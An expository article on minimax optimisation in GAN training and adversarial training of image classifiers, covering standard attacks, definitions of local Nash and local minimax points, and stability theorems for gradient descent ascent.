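# Local minimax points in GAN training and the defence of classifiers against adversarial attacks

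## Two games: generator against discriminator, classifier against attacker

A minimax problem has two players and one payoff, f(x, y). One player chooses x to make the payoff small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The problem, written min over x, max over y of f(x, y), is to find the x that does best against the most damaging reply. Economists and game theorists have studied such problems for decades, and two training methods made them common in machine learning. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network produces images and another judges whether they are real. In adversarial training, a classifier learns from images that an attacker has altered to fool it.

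In both methods x and y are long lists of numbers, and training adjusts them by small steps along the gradient of f, the direction in which f rises fastest. At best, such steps find a local solution, one that no small change improves. What counts as a local solution is much less clear for two players than for a single network that lowers a single loss. With two players, gradient steps may also circle without settling. A 2020 proposal combines the two methods by taking one player out of a GAN and using it as a classifier meant to resist attack.

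### The generator and the discriminator

GANs go back to *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image u, either a real one from the training data or one of the generator's, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that u is real. The game is

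min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(u)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E stands for an average, over real images u in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. A discriminator that gives real images values near 1 and generated images values near 0 pushes both terms up towards zero, their ceiling. The generator has no influence on the first term. It lowers V by producing images that D rates as probably real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side improving until nobody can tell the notes apart.

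For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D(u) = p_data(u) / (p_data(u) + p_G(u)), where p_data and p_G are the densities of real and generated images. An image that is twice as common among real images as among generated ones gets the value 2/3. With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide. So the generator's best choice is to match the data distribution exactly, and D then outputs 1/2 everywhere.

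Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this solution if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and the updates act directly on the distribution p_G, in which the payoff is convex. Real training meets neither condition. It updates the weights of a network that produces p_G, and the payoff is not convex in those weights. Training the discriminator to its optimum in every round would also take too much computation, so the 2014 experiments took one discriminator step for each generator step.

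Common practice also departs from the textbook game in the generator's objective. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images with high confidence, so log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat and gives the generator almost no gradient. The usual remedy is to have the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) points out that the game is then no longer zero-sum, so no single payoff f describes both players. Theorems about min-max problems therefore apply directly to the textbook GAN but only by analogy to many GANs used in practice.

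### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

The second game, between a classifier and an attacker, begins with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a change too small to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong label. They named the altered images adversarial examples. To find one, they held the network's weights fixed and searched near a correctly classified image for one the network mislabelled. The search succeeded for every sample on every network they studied.

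Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 caused every digit to be misclassified. The subject is still open more than a decade later. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same observation, that two images can look identical and get different labels.

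In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation of adversarial examples. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel shifts by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. For an MNIST digit, with 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the score rises by about 78m, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Deep networks are not linear, but they argued that such networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

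The perturbation budget is ε. Under the most common rule, the L∞ limit, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. Other rules limit the Euclidean length of the change (L2) or the number of pixels that change (L0). All of these rules roughly approximate what a person would notice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 8 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A useful L∞ budget is no more than half the pixel range, because a larger one would let the attacker turn any picture plain grey.

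Most tests give the attacker white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and every weight, and can therefore compute how the loss changes with each pixel. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) argued that this assumption is realistic as well as cautious, because an attacker without access can train a substitute network and use adversarial examples made for it against the original.

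Four attacks appear often in the literature. We write L(w, u, k) for the loss of a classifier with weights w on an image u whose correct label is k, and δ for the perturbation.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, spends the whole budget in one step: δ = ε · sign(∇_u L(w, u, k)).
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and after each one moves the image back inside the budget if it has strayed. (Despite the name, it climbs the loss.)
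- The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of δ plus a constant times a penalty that stays positive until the network outputs the label the attacker has chosen.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between labels, and repeats until the label changes.

FGSM and PGD increase the loss within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size, while Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool look for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3 therefore measures something different from accuracy under DeepFool. All four attacks leave the classifier's weights unchanged and use gradients with respect to the image.

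An undefended network resists these attacks poorly. The MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues scored 99.2% on clean digits but 6.4% under FGSM, the simplest of the four. A defence that stops one attack may still fail against a better one. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks. Accuracy under a particular attack is therefore only an upper bound on a classifier's robustness, which may be far lower.

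### Who moves first

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's problem as a game:

min over w of E[ max over δ with |δ| ≤ ε in every pixel of L(w, u + δ, k) ]

The average is over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training of a classifier whose loss stays low under the worst allowed perturbation. The GAN objective has the same form, with the generator in place of the classifier and the discriminator in place of the attacker.

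| | GAN | Robust classification |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff f | V(D, G) | Average loss on perturbed images |
| Min-player x, moves first | Generator's weights | Classifier's weights w |
| Max-player y, moves second | Discriminator's weights | Perturbations δ, one for each image |

The classifying network moves first in robust classification, where it must withstand any attack that follows, but second in a GAN, where it responds to a given generator.

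For some games the order of play makes no difference. Call f convex-concave if it curves upwards (or is straight) in x for every fixed y, and curves downwards (or is straight) in y for every fixed x. If x and y also range over closed, bounded, convex sets, then by the minimax theorem the min over x of the max over y equals the max over y of the min over x. There is also a point from which neither player gains by moving alone.

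Without that curvature, the outcome can depend entirely on who moves first. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) gives the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y). If x moves first, y can always bring the payoff to 1 by choosing π/2 − x, but if y moves first, x can always bring it to −1. No point is optimal for both players, even locally.

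A game with neural networks on both sides falls in this harder class. The GAN payoff is neither convex in the generator's weights nor concave in the discriminator's. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, as a result, the classical conditions for swapping min and max no longer hold, and the guarantees of global convergence are lost too. In robust classification, the outer problem is also not convex and the inner problem is not concave.

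Goodfellow's tutorial explains that if the order were swapped and a GAN's discriminator moved first, the generator's best reply would be to turn every random input into the single image that this discriminator rates most likely to be real. Real GANs often show a partial form of this failure, known as mode collapse, in which many different inputs give nearly the same picture. Goodfellow suspected that this happens because simultaneous gradient steps don't specify which player moves first. Jin and colleagues included the order in their definition of a local solution, the local minimax point, at which no small change in x helps once y can also change slightly in response.

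### Gradient steps and the eigenvalue test

The basic method for all these games is gradient descent ascent (GDA), in which x steps down the gradient of f while y steps up it:

x ← x − (η/γ) ∇_x f(x, y)

y ← y + η ∇_y f(x, y)

Here η is the max-player's step size, and the timescale ratio γ is η divided by the min-player's step size. A large γ lets y come close to a best reply before x has moved far, which partly restores the intended order. For small η, this is nearly equivalent to taking γ steps of y for every step of x. Adversarial training does something similar. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 PGD steps against the classifier for each update of its weights. This isn't quite GDA, because the attack restarts from a random perturbation each time.

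GDA comes to rest only at a fixed point, where both gradients are zero. That says nothing yet about whether the method will get there. A pencil balanced on its tip is at rest too. The test is what happens to a small displacement from the fixed point, and close by, the second derivatives of f settle it. They form the matrix

J = [ −(1/γ) f_xx, −(1/γ) f_xy ; f_yx, f_yy ]

with the semicolon separating its two rows. If the steps are so small that the motion is in effect continuous, a displacement along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ changes over time like e^(λt). It dies out when the real part of λ is negative. The fixed point attracts all nearby starts if every eigenvalue passes this test, and repels some of them if any eigenvalue has a positive real part. A real part of exactly zero leaves the matter undecided.

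With discrete steps, each update multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηλ, so the condition becomes |1 + ηλ| < 1. *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) uses this version. The two conditions agree when steps are small enough. Since |1 + ηλ|² = 1 + 2η·Re(λ) + η²|λ|², a negative real part guarantees a modulus below one for any η smaller than −2·Re(λ)/|λ|².

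The easy case is f(x, y) = x² − y², which is convex in x and concave in y, with its solution at (0, 0). The cross-derivatives vanish, and at γ = 1 both eigenvalues of J are −2, so the point is stable in continuous time. In discrete time, each step multiplies both coordinates by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.1 the factor is 0.8, and ten steps from (1, 1) bring GDA to about (0.11, 0.11). At η = 1.2 the factor is −1.4, so the iterates overshoot the origin by more at each step. For −x² + y², both eigenvalues are +2, and GDA diverges from the origin at any step size, although the origin is still a fixed point.

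Games are harder than ordinary training because the off-diagonal blocks of J have opposite signs. When one network minimizes one loss, the corresponding matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues are real, so a small displacement grows or shrinks along straight lines. In a game, the eigenvalues can be complex, and the players' parameters may spiral.

Ordinary classifiers are trained by gradient descent, and the leading attacks also use gradients. In *Minimax Defense against Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Lindqvist and Izmailov (2020) argued, citing Daskalakis and Panageas, that minimax training ends at points gradient descent cannot reach, so a classifier trained as the discriminator of a GAN should be able to defeat gradient-based attacks. This holds only if gradient descent really cannot reach those points, and if that matters to an attacker who takes gradient steps on the image and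 never changes the weights.

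## Definitions of a local solution

The kind of point where minimax training ends determines whether gradient descent could reach it. Researchers have proposed several definitions of a solution, which give different points even for simple functions of two variables. The definitions differ mostly in what the max-player may do after the min-player has moved.

### Nash points and minimax points

Write (a, b) for a candidate solution, where a is the min-player's choice and b the max-player's. It is a Nash equilibrium if, for all x and y,

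f(a, y) ≤ f(a, b) ≤ f(x, b)

By the left inequality the max-player cannot gain by leaving b, and by the right one the min-player cannot gain by leaving a. Each player moves while the other stays put, which suits games where both choose at the same time. GANs and adversarial training have an order of play, so Jin and colleagues start from the global minimax point, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium:

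f(a, y) ≤ f(a, b) ≤ max over y′ of f(x, y′)

Only the right-hand side differs. When the min-player moves away from a, the max-player now responds with its best reply y′, so a is the choice of x that minimizes the max-player's payoff from its best reply.

A global minimax point exists whenever f is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets. A Nash equilibrium may not exist even then. Finding either is NP-hard in general, so most of the theory concerns local versions. The simplest is the local Nash point, where the Nash inequalities hold for all x within some small distance of a and all y within the same distance of b. (Daskalakis and Panageas call this a local min-max solution, which is easy to confuse with the local minimax point below.)

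The function sin(x + y), for which the order of play decides the outcome, has no local Nash point. At a local Nash point, both gradients must be zero, and f must not curve downwards in x or upwards in y. The gradients of sin(x + y) are zero only where the function equals 1 or −1. Where it equals 1, it curves downwards in both variables, so the min-player can gain by changing x. Where it equals −1, it curves upwards in both, so the max-player can gain by changing y.

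If each player may draw its move from a probability distribution, a Nash equilibrium always exists for a continuous f on closed, bounded sets, and the order of play no longer matters. Jin and colleagues show that the min-player can come close to this equilibrium by choosing uniformly at random among N fixed values of x. For a given accuracy, their N grows in proportion to the number of parameters the max-player has. In a GAN, that could mean training a very large number of generators, so the definitions below all concern a single x and a single y.

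### Why the second player gets its own radius

For (a, b) to be a local minimax point in the sense of Jin and colleagues, there must be a function h, with h(δ) shrinking to zero as δ does, such that for every small enough δ

f(a, y) ≤ f(a, b) ≤ max over y′ within h(δ) of b of f(x, y′)

for all x within δ of a and all y within δ of b. Here δ is a small distance and not an image perturbation.

The two players have separate radii because the max-player may need a larger move to offset a move by the min-player. Take f(x, y) = −x² + xy/2 at the origin. If x moves by δ while y stays at 0, the payoff falls by δ². The max-player can cancel this loss by moving y by 2δ, but moving it by δ recovers only half. The origin would therefore fail a definition with equal radii, even though the max-player can offset every small move of x with a small move of y. Equal radii would also make the set of solutions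 depend on the units of x and y, which it should not, since a generator's weights and a discriminator's weights have no common scale. Requiring h(δ) to shrink to zero with δ keeps the definition local, since otherwise the max-player could respond by moving to a distant maximum.

An equivalent definition is often easier to use. Let g_r(x) be the largest value of f(x, y) for y within r of b. Then (a, b) is a local minimax point if b is a local maximum of f(a, y) and a is a local minimum of g_r for every small r. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, interpret this definition as robust optimisation, in which the min-player guards against a small uncertainty about y.

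They also found that, if f is continuous, the local Nash points are exactly the local minimax points where x minimises g_r over the same region for every r. Every local Nash point is therefore a local minimax point, but the converse is false. For f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy at the origin, g_r(x) = 2r|x| − x², which is at least zero only when |x| ≤ 2r, so the region over which x = 0 is a minimum shrinks with the max-player's radius r. The function sin(x + y) has no local Nash points but infinitely many local minimax points, since wherever x + y = π/2 the max-player can undo any shift of x with an equal and opposite shift of y.

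### Second-order conditions

Suppose first that x and y are single numbers and both gradients are zero at (a, b). If x moves by u and y answers with v, the payoff changes by about

½ f_xx u² + f_xy uv + ½ f_yy v²

If f_yy is negative, the best response to u is v = −(f_xy / f_yy) u. Substituting this into the formula gives ½ (f_xx − f_xy² / f_yy) u². The expression in brackets is the Schur complement, S. With many parameters, S is the matrix f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx, and "> 0" means that a matrix is positive definite, so the function it describes curves upwards in every direction.

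| | Local Nash point | Local minimax point |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Both gradients zero, f_yy ≤ 0, f_xx ≥ 0 | Both gradients zero, f_yy ≤ 0, and S ≥ 0 if f_yy < 0 |
| Sufficient | Both gradients zero, f_yy < 0, f_xx > 0 | Both gradients zero, f_yy < 0, S > 0 |

The condition on y is the same in both columns. For x, a local Nash point requires f to curve upwards, while a local minimax point requires only that S = f_xx − f_xy² / f_yy be positive. When f_yy is negative, the term −f_xy² / f_yy is zero or positive, so a strong enough interaction between the players can make S positive even where f curves downwards in x. Points that meet the sufficient conditions are called strict.

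The origin is a strict local minimax point of f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y² but not a local Nash point. The second derivatives there are f_xx = −2, f_yy = −2 and f_xy = 5. With y fixed at 0 the payoff is −x², so the min-player gains by moving in either direction, and the origin is not a local Nash point. But S = f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy = −2 + 25/2 = 10.5, which is positive. The max-player's best reply to x is y = 2.5x, which makes the payoff 5.25x², so the min-player loses by any move. For example, a step to x = 0.1 lowers f by 0.01 if y stays at 0, but raises it by 0.0525 if y replies. The origin would not be a solution if y moved first, because f curves downwards in x and the min-player would have no local best reply.

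Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) proposed the differential Stackelberg equilibrium in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*. They give each player its own cost, f₁ for the leader and f₂ for the follower, and write the follower's reply as a function r(x) that keeps the gradient of f₂ with respect to y at zero. The leader's cost, f₁(x, r(x)), is then a function of x alone. At a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, the first derivative of this function is zero, its second derivative is positive definite, and the follower is at a strict local optimum. When the two costs are f and −f, this is the same as a strict local minimax point. The definition also applies to the many GANs whose games are not zero-sum.

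### Global solutions that are not local ones

In ordinary minimisation, every global minimum is also a local minimum, but a global minimax point need not be a local minimax point. Jin and colleagues show this with f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, where x is between −1 and 1 and y is between −2π and 2π. For each x, the payoff has two peaks in y, one near −π and one near π. At x = 0 both have height 1. At x = 0.1 the peak near π rises to about 1.063 while the one near −π falls to about 0.937, and at x = −0.1 the heights swap. The max-player takes the higher peak, so the min-player does best at x = 0, and the global minimax points are (0, −π) and (0, π).

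Neither point is stationary. The gradient in x is 0.2y, which has a magnitude of about 0.63 at both, so GDA would not stay at either. The min-player stays at x = 0 because the max-player could respond to a move by jumping to the other peak, but a max-player limited to small moves cannot make that jump. The only stationary point inside the region is the origin, where the objective is at a local minimum in y and the max-player would gain by moving.

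The same function illustrates a problem with an earlier definition, under which whether a point is a local solution can depend on f far from that point. In 1974, Yuri Evtushenko defined (a, b) as a local solution if it is a global minimax point within some neighbourhood of itself. Jin and colleagues point out that the definition requires only one such neighbourhood, which can be large. On the full region, (0, −π) qualifies because the neighbourhood can include the peak near π. If y is restricted to the range from −2π to 0, the point no longer qualifies, although f is unchanged near it. Every local minimax point satisfies Evtushenko's definition, but some points that satisfy it are not even stationary.

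One drawback of local minimax points is that a game may have none. An example is y² − 2xy with both variables between −1 and 1. The payoff curves upwards in y, so it can have a local maximum in y only at an endpoint. If y = 1, the payoff nearby is 1 − 2x, and the min-player wants to increase x. But when x reaches 1, y = 1 becomes a minimum instead of a local maximum. By symmetry, the same argument rules out y = −1. Games without boundaries can also lack local minimax points. Zhang and colleagues give the example −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy on the whole plane, which has global minimax points at x = 0, y = ±1, but no local ones.

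Jin and colleagues prove that a global minimax point is also a local one under two conditions on the max-player's problem. For each fixed x, every local maximum in y must be a global maximum, and f must be strongly concave in y near each such maximum, curving downwards at no less than some fixed rate. The first condition rules out a higher peak elsewhere. Under these conditions, a local minimax point always exists on closed, bounded sets, because a global one does.

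Neural networks rarely meet these conditions. Many discriminators are built from units that pass on a positive input unchanged and shrink or block a negative one. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output the same, so the payoff is flat along some direction in y and is not strongly concave. GANs may still have local minimax points, but the theorem does not guarantee that they exist.

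Quadratic examples can also make local minimax points seem better behaved than they are. Zhang and colleagues proved that a quadratic function on the whole space has a local minimax point exactly when it has a global one, and that every local minimax point of such a function is global. Neither result holds for functions in general. For example, x³ − x − y² has a local minimax point at x = 1/√3, y = 0 but no global one, because the min-player can push the payoff down without limit.

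### Flat directions and calm points

When f is flat in some direction of y, f_yy has no inverse and the Schur complement is undefined. Second derivatives may then not determine whether a point is local minimax. For example, −x² and −x² + xy³ have the same second derivatives at the origin, but the origin is a local minimax point only for the second function, which comes from Zhang and colleagues. In −x², y has no influence and the min-player gains by moving x away from 0. For −x² + xy³, the maximum over |y| ≤ r is g_r(x) = r³|x| − x², which has a sharp local minimum at x = 0.

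Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) note in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* that a point can also meet all the second-order necessary conditions and fail to be a local maximum in y. Adding y⁴ to −x² + 2xy makes the origin such a point. The new term changes no second derivative there, but the payoff at x = 0 becomes y⁴, so the max-player gains by moving away from y = 0. An algorithm that provably reaches points satisfying the necessary conditions may therefore stop at a point that is not local minimax.

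Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*, dealt with flat directions by limiting the response radius. They call a local minimax point calm if this radius can be kept to at most a constant times δ. Hu and Simchi-Levi work through the example −x² + 2xy, where f_yy = 0 and the strict test is inconclusive. If x moves from the origin, the reply y = x/2 brings the payoff back to 0, so a response radius of δ/2 is enough and the origin is calm.

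The origin is a local minimax point of f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy³ − y⁶, but it is not calm. The function equals −(x − y³)², so when x moves away from 0, the max-player can restore the payoff to 0 only by moving y to the cube root of x. A shift of 0.001 in x requires a reply of 0.1, which is 100 times larger, and a shift of 0.000001 requires a reply 10,000 times larger. The reply shrinks to zero with the shift, as the definition of Jin and colleagues requires, but the ratio of reply to shift is unbounded, so the point is not calm. Ma and colleagues show that in smooth games without constraints, every local minimax point with f_yy < 0 is calm, so the distinction matters only where f is flat in y.

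One example comes from fair classification, which aims for a low loss on the category the classifier serves worst. Two categories have losses −x³ + x and −x³, and the max-player gives the first a weight y between 0 and 1 and the second a weight 1 − y, so f = −x³ + xy. At (0, 0), the min-player could gain by increasing x if y stayed fixed, so the point is not a local Nash point. It is calm, however, because the max-player can cancel the gain by raising y to only x².

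### The definitions applied to GANs and classifiers

| | GAN | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Local Nash | No small change to the generator fools the current discriminator better, and no small change to the discriminator judges the current generator better | No small change to the weights lowers the loss on the current perturbed images, and no small change to the perturbations raises it |
| Global minimax | The generator does best when each candidate faces its own best discriminator | The weights have the lowest worst-case loss within the budget |
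| Local minimax | A small change to the generator may fool the current discriminator, but not one that has adjusted slightly | A small change to the weights may help on the current perturbed images, but not after the attacker has adjusted them slightly |
| Calm local minimax | The discriminator's adjustment need be no more than proportional to the generator's change | The attacker's adjustment need be no more than proportional to the change in weights |
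| Differential Stackelberg | A strict local solution that allows the generator an objective of its own | A strict local solution that allows the attacker to maximise a different loss from the one training minimises |

For an ideal GAN, the choice of definition hardly matters. When D outputs 1/2 everywhere, the generator cannot change V, so the global minimax point is also a Nash equilibrium. The definitions can pick out different points when the generator's network cannot match the data, and some such GANs have no Nash equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues suggest that Stackelberg equilibria may suit GANs better, partly because earlier experiments had found successful GANs converging to points that were not Nash equilibria. Those experiments are evidence against requiring a Nash equilibrium, but they do not show that the GANs had reached Stackelberg equilibria.

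At both local Nash and local minimax points, the discriminator's weights locally maximize the payoff with the generator held fixed. This is the same kind of optimum sought in ordinary training of a single network. Lindqvist and Izmailov take their classifier from the discriminator's side of the game, so any special protection against adversarial attacks would have to come from something other than this condition.

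In robust classification, the attacker's perturbation often reaches the limit ε in many pixels, where a larger change would raise the loss further. The gradient of the loss in y is then not zero, so the conditions in the earlier table do not apply unchanged. Zhang and colleagues replace them with the requirement that no permitted direction increases the loss to first order. If every pixel is at its limit and the loss still rises outwards in each, a small change to the weights does not move the attacker's local best reply, so local Nash and local minimax points coincide.

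Neither local concept guarantees security. Both compare the perturbation only with others close to it, while a real attacker may choose any perturbation within the budget. A more damaging perturbation can lie far from the one that training found, just as the two peaks of 0.2xy − cos y lie far apart, and an attack that starts from a different random point may reach it.

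## Theorems on where gradient descent ascent can settle

GDA may never approach some of a game's local solutions, and may converge to points that are not local solutions. Several theorems use the eigenvalues of J to compare the points that attract GDA with the local Nash and local minimax points. How well these sets of points match depends on the timescale ratio γ and on whether f is flat in some direction of y.

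### Almost every start misses the unstable points

Daskalakis and Panageas study GDA with the same step size η for both players, so γ = 1. They assume that f is twice continuously differentiable, that x and y may take any values, and that the gradient of f changes by at most L times the distance moved. If η is below 1/L, the starting points from which GDA converges to an unstable point form a set of zero volume, so GDA has zero probability of converging to an unstable point when its start is drawn from any continuous distribution.

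The function x² + y² is a simple example. The origin is a minimum in y, the variable that the max-player controls. Each GDA step multiplies x by 1 − 2η and y by 1 + 2η, so GDA reaches the origin only from starting points where y is exactly zero, which form a line with zero area in the plane. At η = 0.1, a starting value of y = 0.000001 grows past 1 in 76 steps.

The general proof uses the derivative of a GDA update, which is I + ηJ, where I is the identity matrix. At γ = 1, J is the matrix of second derivatives of f with the signs of its top rows flipped, so it stretches no vector by more than a factor of L. If η is below 1/L, ηJ shrinks every nonzero vector, so I + ηJ cannot send a nonzero vector to zero. The update is therefore locally invertible everywhere and cannot map a region of positive volume onto a surface of zero volume.

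The next step uses the centre-stable manifold theorem, a standard result about dynamical systems. The theorem implies that, near an unstable point, the starting points whose iterates stay close forever all lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, like the line y = 0 in the example. This surface therefore has zero volume. A run that converges to the unstable point must land on this surface at some step k. Because the update is locally invertible, the set of starting points that land there after k steps also has zero volume, and so does the union of these sets over k = 0, 1, 2, ….

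The theorem assumes that the variables are unconstrained, so it does not directly cover adversarial training, where an attacker's perturbation must stay within the budget ε. It also assumes that the payoff is twice differentiable everywhere, which fails for many networks because they contain units with a kink at zero.

### Local Nash points are among the stable points

If GDA converges from a random start, then, it converges to a stable point. Daskalakis and Panageas went on to ask which stationary points are stable, and arrived at a chain of inclusions:

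local Nash points ⊂ stable points of GDA ⊂ stable points of optimistic GDA

The left inclusion holds when the step size is small enough and no eigenvalue of J at the local Nash point has a real part of exactly zero. It follows from the opposite signs of J's off-diagonal blocks, which cancel when J is averaged with its transpose, leaving only −f_xx and f_yy on the diagonal. At a local Nash point, neither of these blocks has a positive eigenvalue. By an inequality of Ky Fan, no eigenvalue of J can have a larger real part than the largest eigenvalue of this average, so every real part is zero or negative, and the eigenvalue condition excludes zero. Strict local Nash points, where f_xx > 0 and f_yy < 0, always meet the eigenvalue condition.

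The only stationary point of f(x, y) = xy is the origin, which is a local Nash point, but the Jacobian J of the gradient descent ascent (GDA) dynamics has eigenvalues i and −i there. Daskalakis and Panageas show that each GDA step with step size η multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the iterates spiral outwards at every step size.

Optimistic GDA is a variant that takes a double step along the current gradient and then subtracts a step along the previous one:

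x_{t+1} = x_t − 2η ∇_x f(x_t, y_t) + η ∇_x f(x_{t−1}, y_{t−1})

y_{t+1} = y_t + 2η ∇_y f(x_t, y_t) − η ∇_y f(x_{t−1}, y_{t−1})

Because each step of optimistic GDA depends on two earlier points, every eigenvalue λ of J gives two multipliers m, the solutions of m² − (1 + 2ηλ)m + ηλ = 0. For step sizes below 1/(2L), Daskalakis and Panageas show that if GDA is stable at a point, neither multiplier exceeds one in modulus. Their definition of stability allows a modulus of exactly one. For f = xy and η = 0.1, the GDA multipliers have modulus 1.005, so GDA does not converge to the origin. Optimistic GDA does, because its multipliers have moduli of about 0.995 and 0.10.

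However, some of the additional stable points of optimistic GDA are not solutions. In ½x² + ½y² + 4xy, the origin is a minimum for both the min-player and the max-player. GDA spirals away from it because the eigenvalues of J are ±i√15, but optimistic GDA converges to it when the steps are small.

In both inclusions, the solutions are a subset of the stable points. Every strict local Nash point attracts GDA from nearby, but GDA can also settle at points that are not local Nash points. The inclusions do not show that GDA, or any other gradient method, is unable to reach the solutions. Lindqvist and Izmailov's argument needs points that gradient descent cannot reach, but the theorems only compare GDA's stable points with the solutions of the same game.

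Daskalakis and Panageas use f(x, y) = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy to show that a stable point need not be a local Nash point. At the origin the eigenvalues of J are −0.2 and −0.55, so GDA converges there, although the min-player could lower f by moving x while y stays at 0. The Schur complement is −0.25 + 0.36 = 0.11, which is positive, so the origin is a strict local minimax point under the later definition of Jin and colleagues. Some of the stable points that looked spurious in 2018 are therefore solutions of the game in which x moves first.

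### Two stability calculations

If x and y are single numbers, J has two eigenvalues, and their sum and product are enough to test stability. The sum is the trace of J and the product is its determinant:

trace = f_yy − f_xx/γ

determinant = (f_xy² − f_xx f_yy)/γ

Both eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. The timescale ratio γ can change the sign of the trace but not that of the determinant.

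The function −x² + 5xy − y², an example from Jin and colleagues, has a strict local minimax point at the origin. The Jacobian of the gradient descent ascent dynamics there has trace −2 + 2/γ and determinant 21/γ, so the origin is stable only if γ is greater than 1.

The function f(x, y) = 1.5x² + 3xy + 0.5y² has f_xx = 3, f_yy = 1 and f_xy = 3. The trace is 1 − 3/γ and the determinant is 6/γ, so the origin is stable only if γ is less than 3. But f curves upwards in y, so the max-player is at a minimum and would gain by any move, which means the origin is neither a local Nash point nor a local minimax point.

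In each of these cases the two eigenvalues are a complex pair, and both have a real part equal to half the trace:

| γ | −x² + 5xy − y² (local minimax) | 1.5x² + 3xy + 0.5y² (not local minimax) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1, unstable | −2.5, stable |
| 1 | 0, closed loops | −1, stable |
| 2 | −0.5, stable | −0.25, stable |
| 3 | −0.67, stable | 0, closed loops |
| 10 | −0.9, stable | +0.35, unstable |

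The trace is the sum of the rates at which the two players move away from the origin on their own. In −x² + 5xy − y², x would move away at the rate 2/γ if y stayed at 0, and y would return at the rate 2 if x stayed at 0. The interaction term makes the pair rotate, so each player's rate affects both coordinates and stability depends only on the average of the two rates. A larger γ slows x, and the average becomes negative. In 1.5x² + 3xy + 0.5y², x returns to the origin and y moves away, so slowing x makes the point unstable.

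At γ = 1, the continuous motion for −x² + 5xy − y² follows ellipses around the origin, on which 5x² − 4xy + 5y² stays constant. GDA takes finite steps, so it drifts outwards. With η = 0.01, it is nearly three times as far from the origin after 1,000 steps as when it started. At γ = 2, the origin is stable for the continuous motion, but GDA converges to it only if η is below about 0.095.

The origin of 1.5x² + 3xy + 0.5y² is a solution of a different game, in which y moves first. The best reply of x to any y is x = −y. The payoff is then −y², which is largest at y = 0. Jin and colleagues call such points local maximin points. At γ = 1, GDA takes the same steps whichever player is supposed to move first, so it can't favour the solutions of one order over the other. This fits Goodfellow's suspicion that simultaneous steps leave the order of play in a GAN unspecified.

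### Why a large timescale ratio restores the order of play

Jin and colleagues rescale x so that the off-diagonal blocks of J again cancel, which shows that strict local Nash points are stable at every γ. They also prove that, for any fixed γ, some function has a strict local minimax point that is unstable. For γ = 100, their construction gives −x² + 0.2xy − 0.005y². The Schur complement at the origin is 2, so the origin is a strict local minimax point, but the trace is −0.01 + 2/γ, which is negative only if γ is above 200. The payoff curves so weakly in y that the max-player responds too slowly even with steps 100 times larger.

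They also prove that for every fixed γ some stable points solve the game in neither order. At γ = 1 an example is

f = x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + ½y₁² − ½x₂² + 2x₂y₂ − y₂²

where the min-player controls x₁ and x₂ and the max-player controls y₁ and y₂. The function splits into two separate games. In the game between x₁ and y₁ the origin is a local maximin point, and in the game between x₂ and y₂ it is a local minimax point. Taken together, they leave the max-player at a minimum in y₁ and the min-player at a maximum in x₂, so the origin is neither. Yet all four eigenvalues have a real part of −½, and GDA converges to it.

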